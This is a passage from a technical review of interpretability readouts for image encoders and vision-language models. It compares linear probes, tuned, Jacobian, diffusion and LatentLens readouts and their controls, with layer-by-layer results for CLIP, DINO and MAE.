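MAE does badly with both readouts, and its scores depend more on the choice of probe than on the choice of token. A small transformer that attends to all of MAE's patches reached 61.03% on CUB, three times the score from averaging the patches. On ImageNet, averaging gave 58.10% and attention pooling gave 67.70%.

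Not all of that gap reflects where the information lies. Wang and Zhang's own method sorts the patches into a learned order and multiplies each by weights that depend only on its place in that order. As a control, they shuffled the order at random. The shuffled version can't give informative patches more weight, yet it reached 63.95% on ImageNet, almost 6 points more than the probe on averaged patches. Its scores are linear in the patches, so averaging the scores over all possible orders gives a linear probe on the averaged patches. Because the training loss is convex, this probe's loss can't be higher than the mean loss of the shuffled version. So there was probably a better linear probe on the averaged patches than the one found in five epochs of training. On CUB, where training lasted 100 epochs, the shuffled version again clearly beat the average for MAE (28.39% against 19.40%) but barely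 did for DINOv2 (68.91% against 68.55%). The scores for averaged patches may therefore understate MAE more than DINOv2.

Kaiming He and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that a linear probe can understate what an encoder offers. When they also fine-tuned the last transformer block of their ViT-L masked autoencoder, its ImageNet accuracy rose from the linear probe's 73.5% to 81.0%. They took this to mean that the features were strong but not linearly separable. But that block has about 12.6 million weights and learned from 1.3 million labelled images, so the result shows only that one more block of computation can get the class from the states of block 23. A more powerful readout can't show how much of the computation needed to identify the class had already happened in the encoder.

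### The translator's loss

For each layer, Belrose and colleagues choose the translator that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}(x)\;\|\;\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_{\text{final}}(x)$ is the model's own output distribution for input $x$. The map starts as the identity, which makes it a logit lens before training. Belrose and colleagues argue that this loss gives the map no incentive to learn more than the model itself has learned. If a classifier mistakes wolves for huskies, for example, training pushes a linear probe towards "wolf" and a translator towards "husky".

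This keeps out knowledge from outside the model, but not knowledge from its later layers. Suppose layer 3 detects only a green background, and the full model classifies 60% of such images as cows and 40% as sheep, always with near certainty. The translator with the lowest loss then gives "cow" a 60% probability for every green background, so "cow" is its top class at layer 3 even when the image shows a sheep. This is the best possible forecast of the final output from that state, but it comes from the correlation between green backgrounds and the model's final answers, since nothing in the state distinguishes a cow from a sheep.

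In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise object that a map trained to match the final output may hide the intermediate steps. They also cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

Belrose and colleagues ran a causal test that supports the translator. They looked for the directions in the state that affected the tuned lens most, then erased each from layer 18 of the language model Pythia 410M. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This makes it unlikely that the translator relies on features the model doesn't use. The test doesn't answer the objection about timing, since both the translator and the model could use "green background" long before the model has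 recognised a cow.

A translator is also less constrained in an image classifier than in a language model. In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a translator has far fewer weights than a new output matrix would. In an image classifier with 768 numbers per state and 1,000 classes, a translator has 590,000 weights and a linear probe has 768,000. With ten classes, the translator still has 590,000, but the probe has only 7,680. Apart from the normalisation, a translator followed by a ten-class head can normally compute anything a linear probe can, so the two differ only in their training targets.

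Linear probes on convolutional image classifiers partly inspired the tuned lens, according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), and Belrose and colleagues thought the method would probably work for other kinds of data. Yet nobody seems to have published a tuned lens for a stand-alone image encoder. Presta and colleagues trained similar modules for each block of CLIP, but they trained them on class captions instead of CLIP's own output. For image tokens inside language models, *LatentLens* (2026) reports that the tuned lens gives little or no gain over the logit lens.

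### A readout based on derivatives

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace the trained map with one that they compute from the model itself. If we change one number in an intermediate state slightly, every number in the final state changes a little in response. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts, over the positions in each text, and over all later positions that a change can affect:

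$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, $J_\ell$ equals the identity matrix plus the average response of the later layers. Without that response, the readout would be the same as the logit lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the matrix comes from the model's own local linearisation and is not fitted to a decoding target. The green background would therefore count towards "cow" only if the later layers, on average, convert green into evidence for cows.

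In the cat-and-dog model, the Jacobian for the class token keeps all three numbers and adds the second to the first. It turns the state (0, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 0), for which the head returns "cat". It leaves (0, 0, 1) unchanged, and the head returns a tie. The translator can use the third number because that number predicts the model's final answer perfectly.

| Number that holds the class at layer 6 | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Translator |
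|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Second | Tie | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Third | Tie | Tie | Correct | Correct |

The Jacobian lens can also miss information that the model uses. If a number counts towards "cat" in indoor photographs and equally strongly against it in outdoor ones, its average effect is zero. The matrix is only a linear approximation for small changes. In the language models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the readings in roughly the first third of the layers were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. A clear reading doesn't mean the layer has finished computing the answer, because the lens shows what later layers tend to compute from the state.

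#### Jacobian lenses on image encoders

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed this matrix for 19 supervised vision transformers. They took the derivative of the final class token with respect to earlier patch tokens. This avoids applying the class head to patch tokens, which it never received in training. After the last block, patch tokens can no longer affect the class token, so the Jacobian is zero, but the class head still gives the correct class for most patch tokens in ViT-B/32.

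Murphy and Brostow used the matrix to find, for each class, the direction in a patch token that most raises the class's score. Adding this direction to every patch raised the logit of the chosen class by 13.5 relative to the average of the other classes. This is strong evidence that the directions can control the output. But each added vector was as long as a typical patch token, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary images produce such states. They studied steering and the geometry of these directions, but no one seems to have plotted, layer by layer, which classes the Jacobian lens ranks first in an image classifier.

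Researchers trained linear probes on DINOv2 and DINOv3 to stand in for the missing class head. They compared each class's nearest neighbours among the probe's class directions with its name's nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 of a baseline with random transformer blocks. A trained probe can therefore provide class names even if its class directions aren't arranged meaningfully. But the overlap measures agreement with language models, so a low value doesn't show that the directions fail to control the probe's output.

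The Jacobian is also useful for models without class names. In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) measured which directions in the patch tokens after block 1 of a small DINOv2 model most affect the final class token. They averaged $J^\top J$ instead of $J$ so that opposite effects on different images don't cancel out. The top 64 of the 384 directions accounted for 76.5% of the total sensitivity. They then measured distances between original and distorted images using only these 64 directions. On a standard set of distorted photographs, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.850 with human judgements, compared with 0.784 for all 384 directions weighted equally. The distances show which changes matter to the encoder but don't name them.

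Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, obtained words from an image encoder's patch tokens by computing the Jacobian from those tokens through an attached language model to its vocabulary. At first, very different images gave the same top-scoring words. Huang and Wang fixed this by subtracting the average state over a set of ordinary photographs before applying the matrix. This helps because a derivative describes changes from a starting point, and multiplying the whole state by $J_\ell$ uses zero as that point, so everything that images have in common enters the word scores. A translator can absorb this shared part in its constant $b_\ell$, but the Jacobian lens has no such term. The words also depend on the attached language model, so they describe the combined system more than the image encoder.

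### Controls

A control task checks how much a probe can achieve by learning arbitrary associations. Barez and colleagues describe the version by Hewitt and Liang (2019), who train the same kind of probe on random labels and define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Assigning whole classes to random groups is a better control for images than giving each image its own random label, because labels assigned image by image have no pattern that carries over to new images. Suppose a probe separates living things from objects across the 1,000 ImageNet classes with 95% accuracy, and we train a second probe to separate two random groups of the same classes. If the second probe reaches 91%, the selectivity is only 4 points, and most of the first probe's success could come from recognising individual classes and learning which group each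 belongs to. This is a serious possibility because a linear probe can separate almost any random split of a set of points when there are no more than about two points per dimension. If each class formed a tight cluster, it would act much like a single point, and 768 dimensions would be plenty for 1,000 classes.

A random-network baseline checks how much of a probe's score is due to the encoder's training. We train the same probe on an encoder with the same architecture but random weights. This encoder still passes on colour and coarse layout, so the probe may recognise a goldfish from a patch of orange. Only the difference between the two scores can be attributed to training. Murphy and Brostow ran a similar check on their class directions. When they replaced the trained blocks with random ones, the steering effect fell from 6.39 to 1.81 logits. More than a quarter of the effect therefore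 remained without trained blocks, presumably because the residual stream carries a direction to the head even if the blocks do nothing useful.

The same baseline would suit a tuned lens for images. One could train a translator to predict a classifier's output from the states of a random network. Its accuracy would show how well a trained map can reproduce the classifier's output from simple image properties, without the classifier's intermediate computation.

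Both controls work best with simple probes. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex map could make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen algorithm. Barez and colleagues also describe a way to score probes on simplicity as well as accuracy.

Neither control shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests this by erasing the probe's direction $w$ from the state and letting the model continue:

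$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

A drop in accuracy shows that the model relied on something along that direction. Barez and colleagues warn that the absence of a drop doesn't rule this out. If the second number in the cat-and-dog model holds the class, the later layers use it, but erasing it leaves every answer correct because the patch tokens also supply the class. Recording the model's logits as well as its answers would show the effect of the erasure.

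## Decoding image representations through a diffusion model or a language model

Training a probe requires choosing in advance which property to look for. Takatsuki and colleagues note that many probes together could show more of a layer than class names do, but that it is unclear which properties they should cover, or how many. A second model can serve as the decoder instead. A diffusion model turns a state into a picture, where an observer may notice a pose or a background that nobody thought to look for. A language model turns the state into words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Some of what either decoder produces comes from what it has already learned about images or text, not from the state.

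### The diffusion lens

Kandinsky 2.2 is an image generator that can generate a picture from the output of a CLIP image encoder, ViT-bigG/14, which has 48 blocks with 16 attention heads each. The generator's diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the CLIP embedding. It can therefore be used as a pictorial readout for the encoder without further training.

Toker and colleagues proposed the diffusion lens in 2024 to study the text encoders of text-to-image diffusion models. The method applies the encoder's final normalisation to an intermediate state and passes the result to the diffusion model in place of the final embedding. The diffusion model takes the place of the logit lens's output layer and produces an image. Takatsuki and colleagues applied the method to Kandinsky's image encoder, using eight ImageNet validation images. For a photograph of a cup,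 the generated images began to resemble the input at around layer 30, a relative depth of about 0.6.

Text encoders gave meaningful pictures from layer 0, and Takatsuki and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference between images and text. A more specific explanation may be that the encoders start from different inputs. A text encoder's input already consists of word vectors for the things to draw. CLIP's class token starts as a constant, so pictures decoded from it in early layers could hardly depend on the photograph, even if the patch tokens already held a lot of information about it. Takatsuki and colleagues list decoding patch tokens as future work for understanding early layers.

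The lens worked badly on single attention heads. Many heads produced similar pictures that had little to do with the input and often differed from the picture produced from the full residual stream. A few heads in the last layers did better, such as one in layer 47 that produced something like a snake.

### Steering one component

The diffusion steering lens is their remedy. It shows the direct effect of one component as follows.

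1. Run the encoder on the real image and record the component's output, $x$.
2. Run it on an image of Gaussian noise and record the output of every component. The chosen component's output in this run is $x^*$.
3. In the noise run, replace $x^*$ with
$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*), \qquad \alpha = 100.$$
4. Hold every later attention head and MLP at its output from the noise run, so that none of them can respond to the change.
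5. Give the resulting embedding to the diffusion model, which draws it in 25 steps.

Because the residual stream is a sum and step 4 freezes everything after the change, the final state must be

$$z_{\text{final}} = z^*_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(x - x^*)$$

where $z^*_{\text{final}}$ is the final state of the noise run. This explains why $\alpha$ has to be large. Suppose $z^*_{\text{final}}$ has length 50 and $x - x^*$ has length 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the decoder receives almost exactly the embedding of noise. With $\alpha = 100$, the head's part is twice as long as the rest. Takatsuki and colleagues indeed found that low values gave noisy pictures and that values above 10 gave stable ones.

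The amplification also means that the pictures show what a head writes but not how much it writes. The final normalisation rescales the state, so once the head's part dominates, its original size hardly matters. A head that barely affects the real embedding can give as clear a picture as a head that determines it. The cosine between a CLIP component and a caption likewise ignores the component's size.

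The steering lens revealed useful heads in earlier layers, such as a layer 36 head whose picture matched the picture from the residual stream. Much of the improvement may come from subtracting $x^*$. If a head writes a large constant for every input, the plain diffusion lens mostly draws that constant, which would explain why so many heads looked alike. Decoding $x - x^*$ directly, without amplification or frozen components, would show whether the rest of the procedure adds anything.

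### The two ablation tests

Takatsuki and colleagues first tested whether heads with more faithful pictures have more effect on the encoder's output. They measured how similar each head's picture was to the input image, then removed the head and measured how much the output changed. Both comparisons used cosine similarity in CLIP's embedding space. When the pictures came from the steering lens, removing heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the output more. The relation was weaker for pictures from the plain diffusion lens.

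Some heads had faithful pictures but made little difference when removed. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest that other components compensated for the loss, which researchers call the Hydra effect. An equally good explanation is that the pictures don't show magnitude, so a head with a tiny contribution could look important in its picture but have little effect in the model. Comparing each head's effect with the length of $x - x^*$ would help to distinguish these explanations.

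For the second test, they pasted an object such as a flower onto the ImageNet images and decoded every head. LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, judged whether a flower was clearly the main subject of the picture decoded from each head. They then removed the "yes" heads, from the last layer to the first. This moved the output back towards that of the original image, and by more than removing the same number of randomly chosen "no" heads from each layer did in 50 repetitions. The output followed almost the same path as with a method that chose heads by directly measuring their effect on the output. Clocks, cars, Santa figures and fences gave similar results.

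This is good evidence that the pictures show which heads carry the pasted object. But the test only requires a yes or no about a prominent object, so it barely tests whether a picture's finer details are right. Eight images is also a small sample, and all the results come from one encoder. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that steering may change a representation's content and that the diffusion model can introduce artefacts. The method also requires a diffusion model trained on the encoder's embeddings, and they leave other encoders to future work.

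### How much of the picture the decoder supplies

Diffusion models are trained to produce sharp images, so a sharp decoded image is not evidence that the state is detailed. Suppose a state determines only that the image shows a dog outdoors. A masked autoencoder's decoder, trained on squared error, would blur everything it couldn't determine. A diffusion model would produce one detailed possibility, such as a terrier with a red collar on a lawn. The terrier, collar and lawn would come from the model's training on dog photographs.

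Takatsuki and colleagues don't measure how much of the decoded picture comes from the decoder rather than the state. A simple check is to decode the same state several times from different random noise. If the dog's breed changes each time, the state doesn't determine it. If a detail stays the same, that is weaker evidence that it comes from the state, since the decoder may add a lawn to nearly every dog. A better check is to change the photograph, for example by replacing the lawn with snow, and see whether the decoded picture changes too. The pasted objects are a check of this kind. A decoder would not add a flower to a photograph of something else on its own, so the flower must come from the state, although the decoder may supply details such as the petals.

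The measure of resemblance compares pictures in CLIP's embedding space, so it can't penalise errors in details that CLIP ignores.

### Image tokens inside a language model

We can use a vision-language model to read image representations as words. In LLaVA 1.5, a CLIP image encoder turns the image into 576 patch tokens, and a small network called an adapter maps each one to a vector the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes these image tokens together with the question. At any of its layers, we can apply the logit lens to an image token and list the highest-scoring words.

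This method reads the layers of the language model, not the image encoder. The image has passed through the encoder before the first reading, so we can't infer from a word that appears at layer 25 what CLIP had computed halfway through its own blocks. To read an earlier encoder layer this way, we would have to send its tokens through an adapter trained on a different layer's states.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) introduced this use of the logit lens in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They note that Jiang and colleagues reached similar results independently and that Wu and colleagues saw comparable patterns. They took 170 photographs, each with a large object, and measured the share of the object's image tokens that had the object's name as their top word. At the layer where this share was highest for each image, it averaged 23.7%, and that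 layer was on average 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the average share was 6.5% and the average layer was 25.1 of 29.

Picking the best layer for each image raises these percentages, but the strict criterion lowers them, since many of the words it rejected were reasonable. Tokens on a patterned sweater gave "diam" and "cross", presumably for a diamond pattern, and tokens on a switch gave the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. Neo and colleagues were surprised that the lens worked, because the language model is not trained to predict words at image positions.

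Neo and colleagues conclude that some words in the lens output may be artefacts of the language model's processing. In a picture of apples, the lens decoded background tokens as numbers that could have been a count of the apples. Replacing those tokens with an average token didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared.

Their ablation experiment is more informative about the image encoder, because it changes the image tokens before the language model processes them. They replaced the tokens at an object's location and the tokens next to them, about 33 on average, with an average token. LLaVA then failed to mention the object in 72% of the images where it had previously mentioned it. The rate was 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens, and 49% when they replaced the 40 tokens that a gradient method ranked highest. The encoder and adapter therefore deliver much of the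 information about an object at its location. The effect may be smaller in ordinary photographs, since the study kept only images with a small object that the model could no longer identify once noise covered it.

### Why the output matrix is a poor dictionary for image tokens

A language model's output matrix scores possible next tokens, which don't always describe the current one. In an example from *LatentLens*, the logit lens decoded the image token for the written word "couch" as "potato", a plausible continuation. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes a related problem in layers 26 to 28 of a language model, where image tokens decoded to commas, "a" and "in". After a component shared by text representations was removed, the same tokens decoded to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". These are selected examples, but Huang and Wang had to make a similar correction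 before their Jacobian readout gave different words for different images.

*LatentLens* replaces the output matrix with examples of words in context. It runs about three million short image descriptions through the language model and stores the states of their words at eight layers. For each image token, it finds the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity and returns their words and the phrases they came from. For example, a token covering part of a clock tower might return "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks". The stored state can come from a different layer than the image token.

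The study compared LatentLens with the logit lens and with an embedding lens, which uses the language model's input word vectors, in 15 vision-language models. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words for each image token fitted the region around the token or something else in the image. Averaged over models and layers, at least one word fitted for 68% of image tokens with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. GPT-5 agreed with the human judgement in 84% of 1,020 cases.

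The comparison could favour LatentLens, since its stored phrases all describe pictures, while a general vocabulary includes punctuation and word fragments. A measurement early in training suggests that this isn't the main reason for its high score. After only 100 training steps of the adapter, the same phrases gave a score of 12% for one model, compared with 71% at the end. But the criterion for counting a token as interpretable is lenient. When the researchers trained the adapter only to identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, 38% of its tokens still met the criterion, because of a few generic words such as "upper" and "background".

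Three of the 15 models use DINOv2, which was trained without text, and their tokens were about as interpretable as those of the other models. In these three models, the adapter learned from captions how to convert DINOv2's states for the language model. The words are therefore evidence that DINOv2's states contain something captions can describe, but not that DINOv2 organises images by such words. These models also wrote worse captions, averaging 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8 for models with CLIP or SigLIP.

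LatentLens also changes the interpretation of the depth curves. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of tokens were interpretable in the early layers of all nine models trained for the study, rising to 60% to 80% in the late layers of some. With LatentLens, most tokens were interpretable at every layer, including the input. In models with a frozen language model, image tokens also changed little, and their cosine similarity with their input state often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers. Much of the rise in these models therefore probably reflects a better match with the output matrix, not new content. Neo and colleagues interpret such a rise as the language model refining image tokens towards words. This may explain more of the curve in Qwen2-VL, where training also changed the language model and the image tokens changed far more.

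### The tuned lens on image tokens

A translator might correct this mismatch. The *LatentLens* study trained one per layer on about 1.15 million image tokens from 2,000 images, for four pairs of language model and image encoder. The table gives the percentage of interpretable tokens, averaged across layers.

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
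| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens gained 1.8 points on the first pair and did worse on the other three. For OLMo-7B with CLIP, it improved results in the early layers but lost 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31.

The training target probably explains this. A translator learns to reproduce the model's final output at the same position, but the training loss of these vision-language models covers only the caption, so they aren't trained to make the final output at an image token describe the image. If that output is often a comma, a perfect translator will often return a comma at every layer, even where the ordinary logit lens would return "bench". The result is a reason to doubt the target at these positions, but translators may still suit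 image classifiers, whose final output does name the image.

### Information below the top words

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of commas by comparing only words that could answer the same question. If an object is red, the score for an image token is the share of other colour words that rank below "red". "Red" can rank 900th in the whole vocabulary and still score 0.9 if nine of ten other colours rank lower. A classifier then combines the scores from all layers to decide whether the image tokens contain evidence for the right answer. In these models the image tokens come before the question and can't attend to it, so the evidence can't have come from the question's wording.

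They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. As a check, they increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected errors at twice the rate when the classifier had found evidence as when it hadn't. The layer at which the evidence became readable depended on the model and the attribute.

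Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information the projection to words loses. They asked three vision-language models whether a certain object was in an image and trained linear probes on the position where the model gives its one-word answer, not on the image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best hidden layer identified the object's colour, out of eight, with 85% accuracy. A probe on only the final logits of "yes" and "no" reached 14%, about chance, but one on the 30 to 40 highest logits reached 84%. Some questions named the colour, which makes this easier, but probes also recovered attributes that the question didn't mention. A list of the highest-scoring words can therefore omit the colour even when their exact scores encode it.

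Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that probes on the hidden states did best at intermediate layers, though the last layer was typically about as good. Probes on logits that a tuned lens had projected from each layer did best at the last layer. The logit probes may have done worse at intermediate layers partly because the lens's translators were trained on ordinary text without images.

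## When category and meaning become readable under each training objective

To compare how early different encoders represent an object's category, we need a readout that works on all of them. Only supervised models have a class head, and only encoders like CLIP embed images in the same space as captions. Broad comparisons therefore use trained probes, nearest neighbours or clustering, which require only hidden states from the model.

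### An early comparison of six encoders

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six ViT-B/16 encoders layer by layer: a supervised classifier, CLIP, DINO, MAE, MoCo v3 and BEiT. MoCo v3 learns to produce similar vectors for two views of one image and different vectors for views of different images. The BEiT checkpoint was not fine-tuned on labels. These encoders date from 2020 and 2021, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it covers more objectives on a single architecture than the newer studies below.

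One test classified ImageNet images by nearest neighbours, using the class token and the 20 most similar training images. The table gives each encoder's best block out of 12. Random vectors scored 0.10%.

| Encoder | Best accuracy (%) | Best block |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.79 | 12 |
| DINO | 76.06 | 12 |
| CLIP | 75.75 | 12 |
| MoCo v3 | 71.59 | 12 |
| MAE | 45.19 | 12 |
| BEiT | 26.84 | 8 |

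DINO and CLIP ended with almost the same accuracy. DINO and MoCo v3 gained accuracy earlier in the network, while CLIP and the supervised model improved sharply in the last few blocks.

Walmer and colleagues also used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without labels, to sort 5,000 images from 50 classes into 50 groups at every layer. They measured purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their group. A group of 80 dogs and 20 cats has a purity of 80%. In the supervised model, purity rose earlier for the averaged patch tokens than for the class token. Its class-token accuracy therefore jumps late partly because category information reaches that token late. This fits the *Lab Note* result that swapping early class tokens between images does almost no harm.

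In supervised and CLIP models with 24 blocks, purity followed the same curve as in the 12-block models when plotted against relative depth, which is a good reason to compare models by relative depth rather than block number. In MAE, however, purity rose earlier in the larger versions.

The ranking in the table favours the supervised model, which was trained on the same labels that the test uses. It also probably understates MAE, since Wang and Zhang got much higher accuracy from a frozen MAE with attention pooling. Even so, 45% is high for a class token that had no training target of its own.

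Shekhar, Bordes and Vincent (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, likewise found that linear probes classify better on encoders trained to match views of an image than on encoders trained to reconstruct it. They attribute the gap to what each objective makes the encoder keep or ignore. Fine-tuning made the reconstruction models more similar to the view-matching models.

All six encoders separated objects from backgrounds early. Walmer and colleagues compared attention maps from the best head in each layer with hand-drawn outlines, and the overlap levelled off around blocks 3 to 6. An encoder can therefore locate the object well before its class token is useful for naming it.

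### What each block adds on the way to objects

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) examined what appears before object categories in a supervised ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. Each model has 12 blocks, and each block's MLP has 768 outputs. For every output, the study found the images that activated it most, then used CLIP to choose the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000.

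In all four models, colours were the most common kind of label in the first block and had almost disappeared by the last. In the supervised model, 19 outputs of the first layer were labelled simply "green". Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks, and objects and organisms dominated the late ones. The number of different labels per layer started at fewer than 100 and roughly doubled.

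The training objective mainly changed the proportions of the different kinds of label. MAE had the fewest distinct labels, with more emphasis on textures and materials. About a quarter of CLIP's labelled outputs in late layers concerned activities such as fishing or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention them. In DINOv2, object labels increased steeply in the last block.

These labels describe only what each MLP produces, so they can miss other information that is readable at that depth. An early block may add "green" to the residual stream, where it can remain readable to the end even if no later block adds it again. The study also kept only labels that scored above their layer's average, which leaves a little over 300 labelled outputs in almost every layer, however good the layer's labels are overall.

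### Pictures and printed words for the same thing

A probe that recognises horses might rely on brown fur and long legs. A harder test is whether the encoder represents a photograph of a horse and an image of the printed word "horse" in a similar way. *Reading Between the Layers* tests this at every layer of CLIP, DINO and MAE encoders. It describes them as having about 1 billion parameters and the same training data, but CLIP's image encoder, a ViT-H/14, has only about 630 million, so greater size can't explain CLIP's better results.

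The main experiment uses 143 classes from Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, with 50 photographs per class. For each class, the researchers also rendered the name as an image, varying the font, size and background. They then trained linear probes on the frozen states of each layer and tested the probes in three ways.

- Image recognition: train and test on photographs.
- Word recognition: train and test on printed words.
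- Transfer: train on photographs and test on words, then the reverse, and average the two accuracies.

Tasks with different numbers of classes have different chance levels, so the paper converts accuracy to a percentage accuracy gain:

$$\mathrm{PAG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}}}{100 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}}$ is chance accuracy, so guessing gives a gain of 0 and a perfect probe gives 1. An accuracy of 50% gives a gain of 0.33 with four classes, where chance is 25%, but almost 0.50 with 143 classes, where chance is 0.7%.

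In CLIP, image recognition rose steeply from a relative depth of 0.4 and word recognition from 0.6. Transfer increased noticeably only after 0.9, roughly the last three blocks of a 32-block ViT-H. In DINO and MAE, image and word recognition were both high by 0.6 to 0.7, but transfer stayed near chance at every depth. Repeating the experiment with the 1,000 ImageNet classes gave the same pattern.

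The probe can recognize words by their shape, because it was trained on the same words in other fonts. High word recognition therefore doesn't show that the encoder represents what the words mean. Of the three tests, only transfer requires a connection between a word and the thing it names.

#### Why transfer might fail or appear late

A model may still connect photographs with printed words even if a probe trained on the photographs fails on the words. Suppose a photograph of a horse has the state (1, 0) and a photograph of a dog has (−1, 0). The printed words have the same states plus (5, 0), because they all show letters on a plain background, so "horse" is (6, 0) and "dog" is (4, 0). A probe trained on the photographs labels an image "horse" when the first number is positive, so it labels both words "horse" and does no better than chance. If the average word state, (5, 0), were subtracted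 first, the probe would label both words correctly.

In *Reading Between the Layers*, a two-dimensional map of DINO's states shows photographs and words separated at all depths, as such an offset would cause. Repeating the test after subtracting the average state for each kind of image would show whether the offset hides categories that photographs and words share in DINO and MAE.

The paper takes the order in CLIP to mean that the connection can form only after image recognition and word recognition have matured. The order fits this, but it would also follow from CLIP's training error applying only to the final embedding. According to a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that the paper cites, about half of CLIP's training images contain text, and most of these have captions that repeat it. A photograph of a horse and a picture of the word "horse" should therefore both end up near captions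 containing "horse" in the final embedding, but they don't have to be close to each other in earlier layers. Testing for a dependence would require disrupting word recognition at depth 0.6 and checking whether the connection at 0.9 disappears.

#### The look-alike word control

For 90 classes, the researchers chose an unrelated word that differs by one letter, such as "house" for "horse" or "noose" for "goose". For each photograph, with state $p$, they computed the gap

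$$g = \cos(p, r) - \cos(p, s)$$

in which $r$ stands for the state of the right word and $s$ for that of the look-alike. A positive gap means that the photograph is closer to the right word. In the early and middle layers of all three models, the photograph was about equally similar to both words. In CLIP's deepest layers both similarities fell, but the one for the right word fell less, which opened a growing gap. DINO and MAE showed no such gap.

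This rules out that CLIP matches photographs only to the rough shape of a word. The paper says the control was meant to rule out a learned association without further understanding, but it doesn't do that. Photographs of horses rarely come with the caption "house", so an encoder that had only memorised which words accompany which pictures would also pass.

#### Retrieval and relations between objects

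Retrieval by cosine similarity, which involves no probe, showed the same contrast, with CLIP improving in late layers and the 1B DINO and MAE performing at chance. The paper then used scenes composed from 20 kinds of fruit, with printed descriptions such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" or "apple right of banana". In its deepest layers, CLIP ranked a matching item first at rates that were low but well above chance. It did best on number, then size, then direction.

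The paper concludes that the late layers represent such relations, but above-chance accuracy is not enough to show this. The tests of number and size each have 80 labels (20 fruits with four options each), so guessing succeeds 1.25% of the time. An encoder that recognises the fruit and guesses the number or size would score 25%. Only scores above 25% would be evidence that CLIP represents number or size.

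The weak result for direction is also hard to interpret because the test's 1,520 labels include pairs that describe the same scene, such as "apple right of banana" and "banana left of apple". If only the label used to create the scene counts as correct, even a perfect readout would score about 50%.

### Spelling, grammar and meaning in printed words

The paper also trained probes on printed words alone to find out which of their properties are readable at each depth.

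| Level | What the probe predicts | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Whether the word contains a given letter | 200 words for each of 26 letters |
| Spelling | Which of four length ranges the word falls in | 1,200 words |
| Grammar | Noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 800 words |
| Meaning | One of ten categories, such as animal or tool | 500 words |
| Meaning | Abstract or concrete | 1,000 words |

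Longer words are wider, so a probe could predict word length from width alone. The researchers therefore replaced each word with a plain rectangle of the same width and subtracted a probe's gain on the rectangles. They applied the same correction to the abstract-or-concrete test, because abstract words tend to be longer.

In CLIP, spelling became readable early and grammar peaked at intermediate depths. Meaning became clearly readable only at a relative depth of about 0.9, where transfer from pictures to words also increased. The 1B DINO and MAE models had strong spelling scores, much weaker grammar scores and almost no signal for meaning.

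The meaning probes are better evidence than the word-recognition probes because they are tested on words absent from their training set. For a probe to place "sheep" among the animals, the encoder must represent it somewhat like "horse" and "goat", although the words look different.

The grammar probe could rely partly on spelling, since many English adverbs end in "-ly". That might explain why its scores peak between those for spelling and meaning. A second version reduces this concern by using words that can belong to several classes, such as noun and verb. The target word is circled in a five-word phrase, so its letters help less. CLIP showed a similar trend in this version.

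### A larger DINO model connects words and pictures

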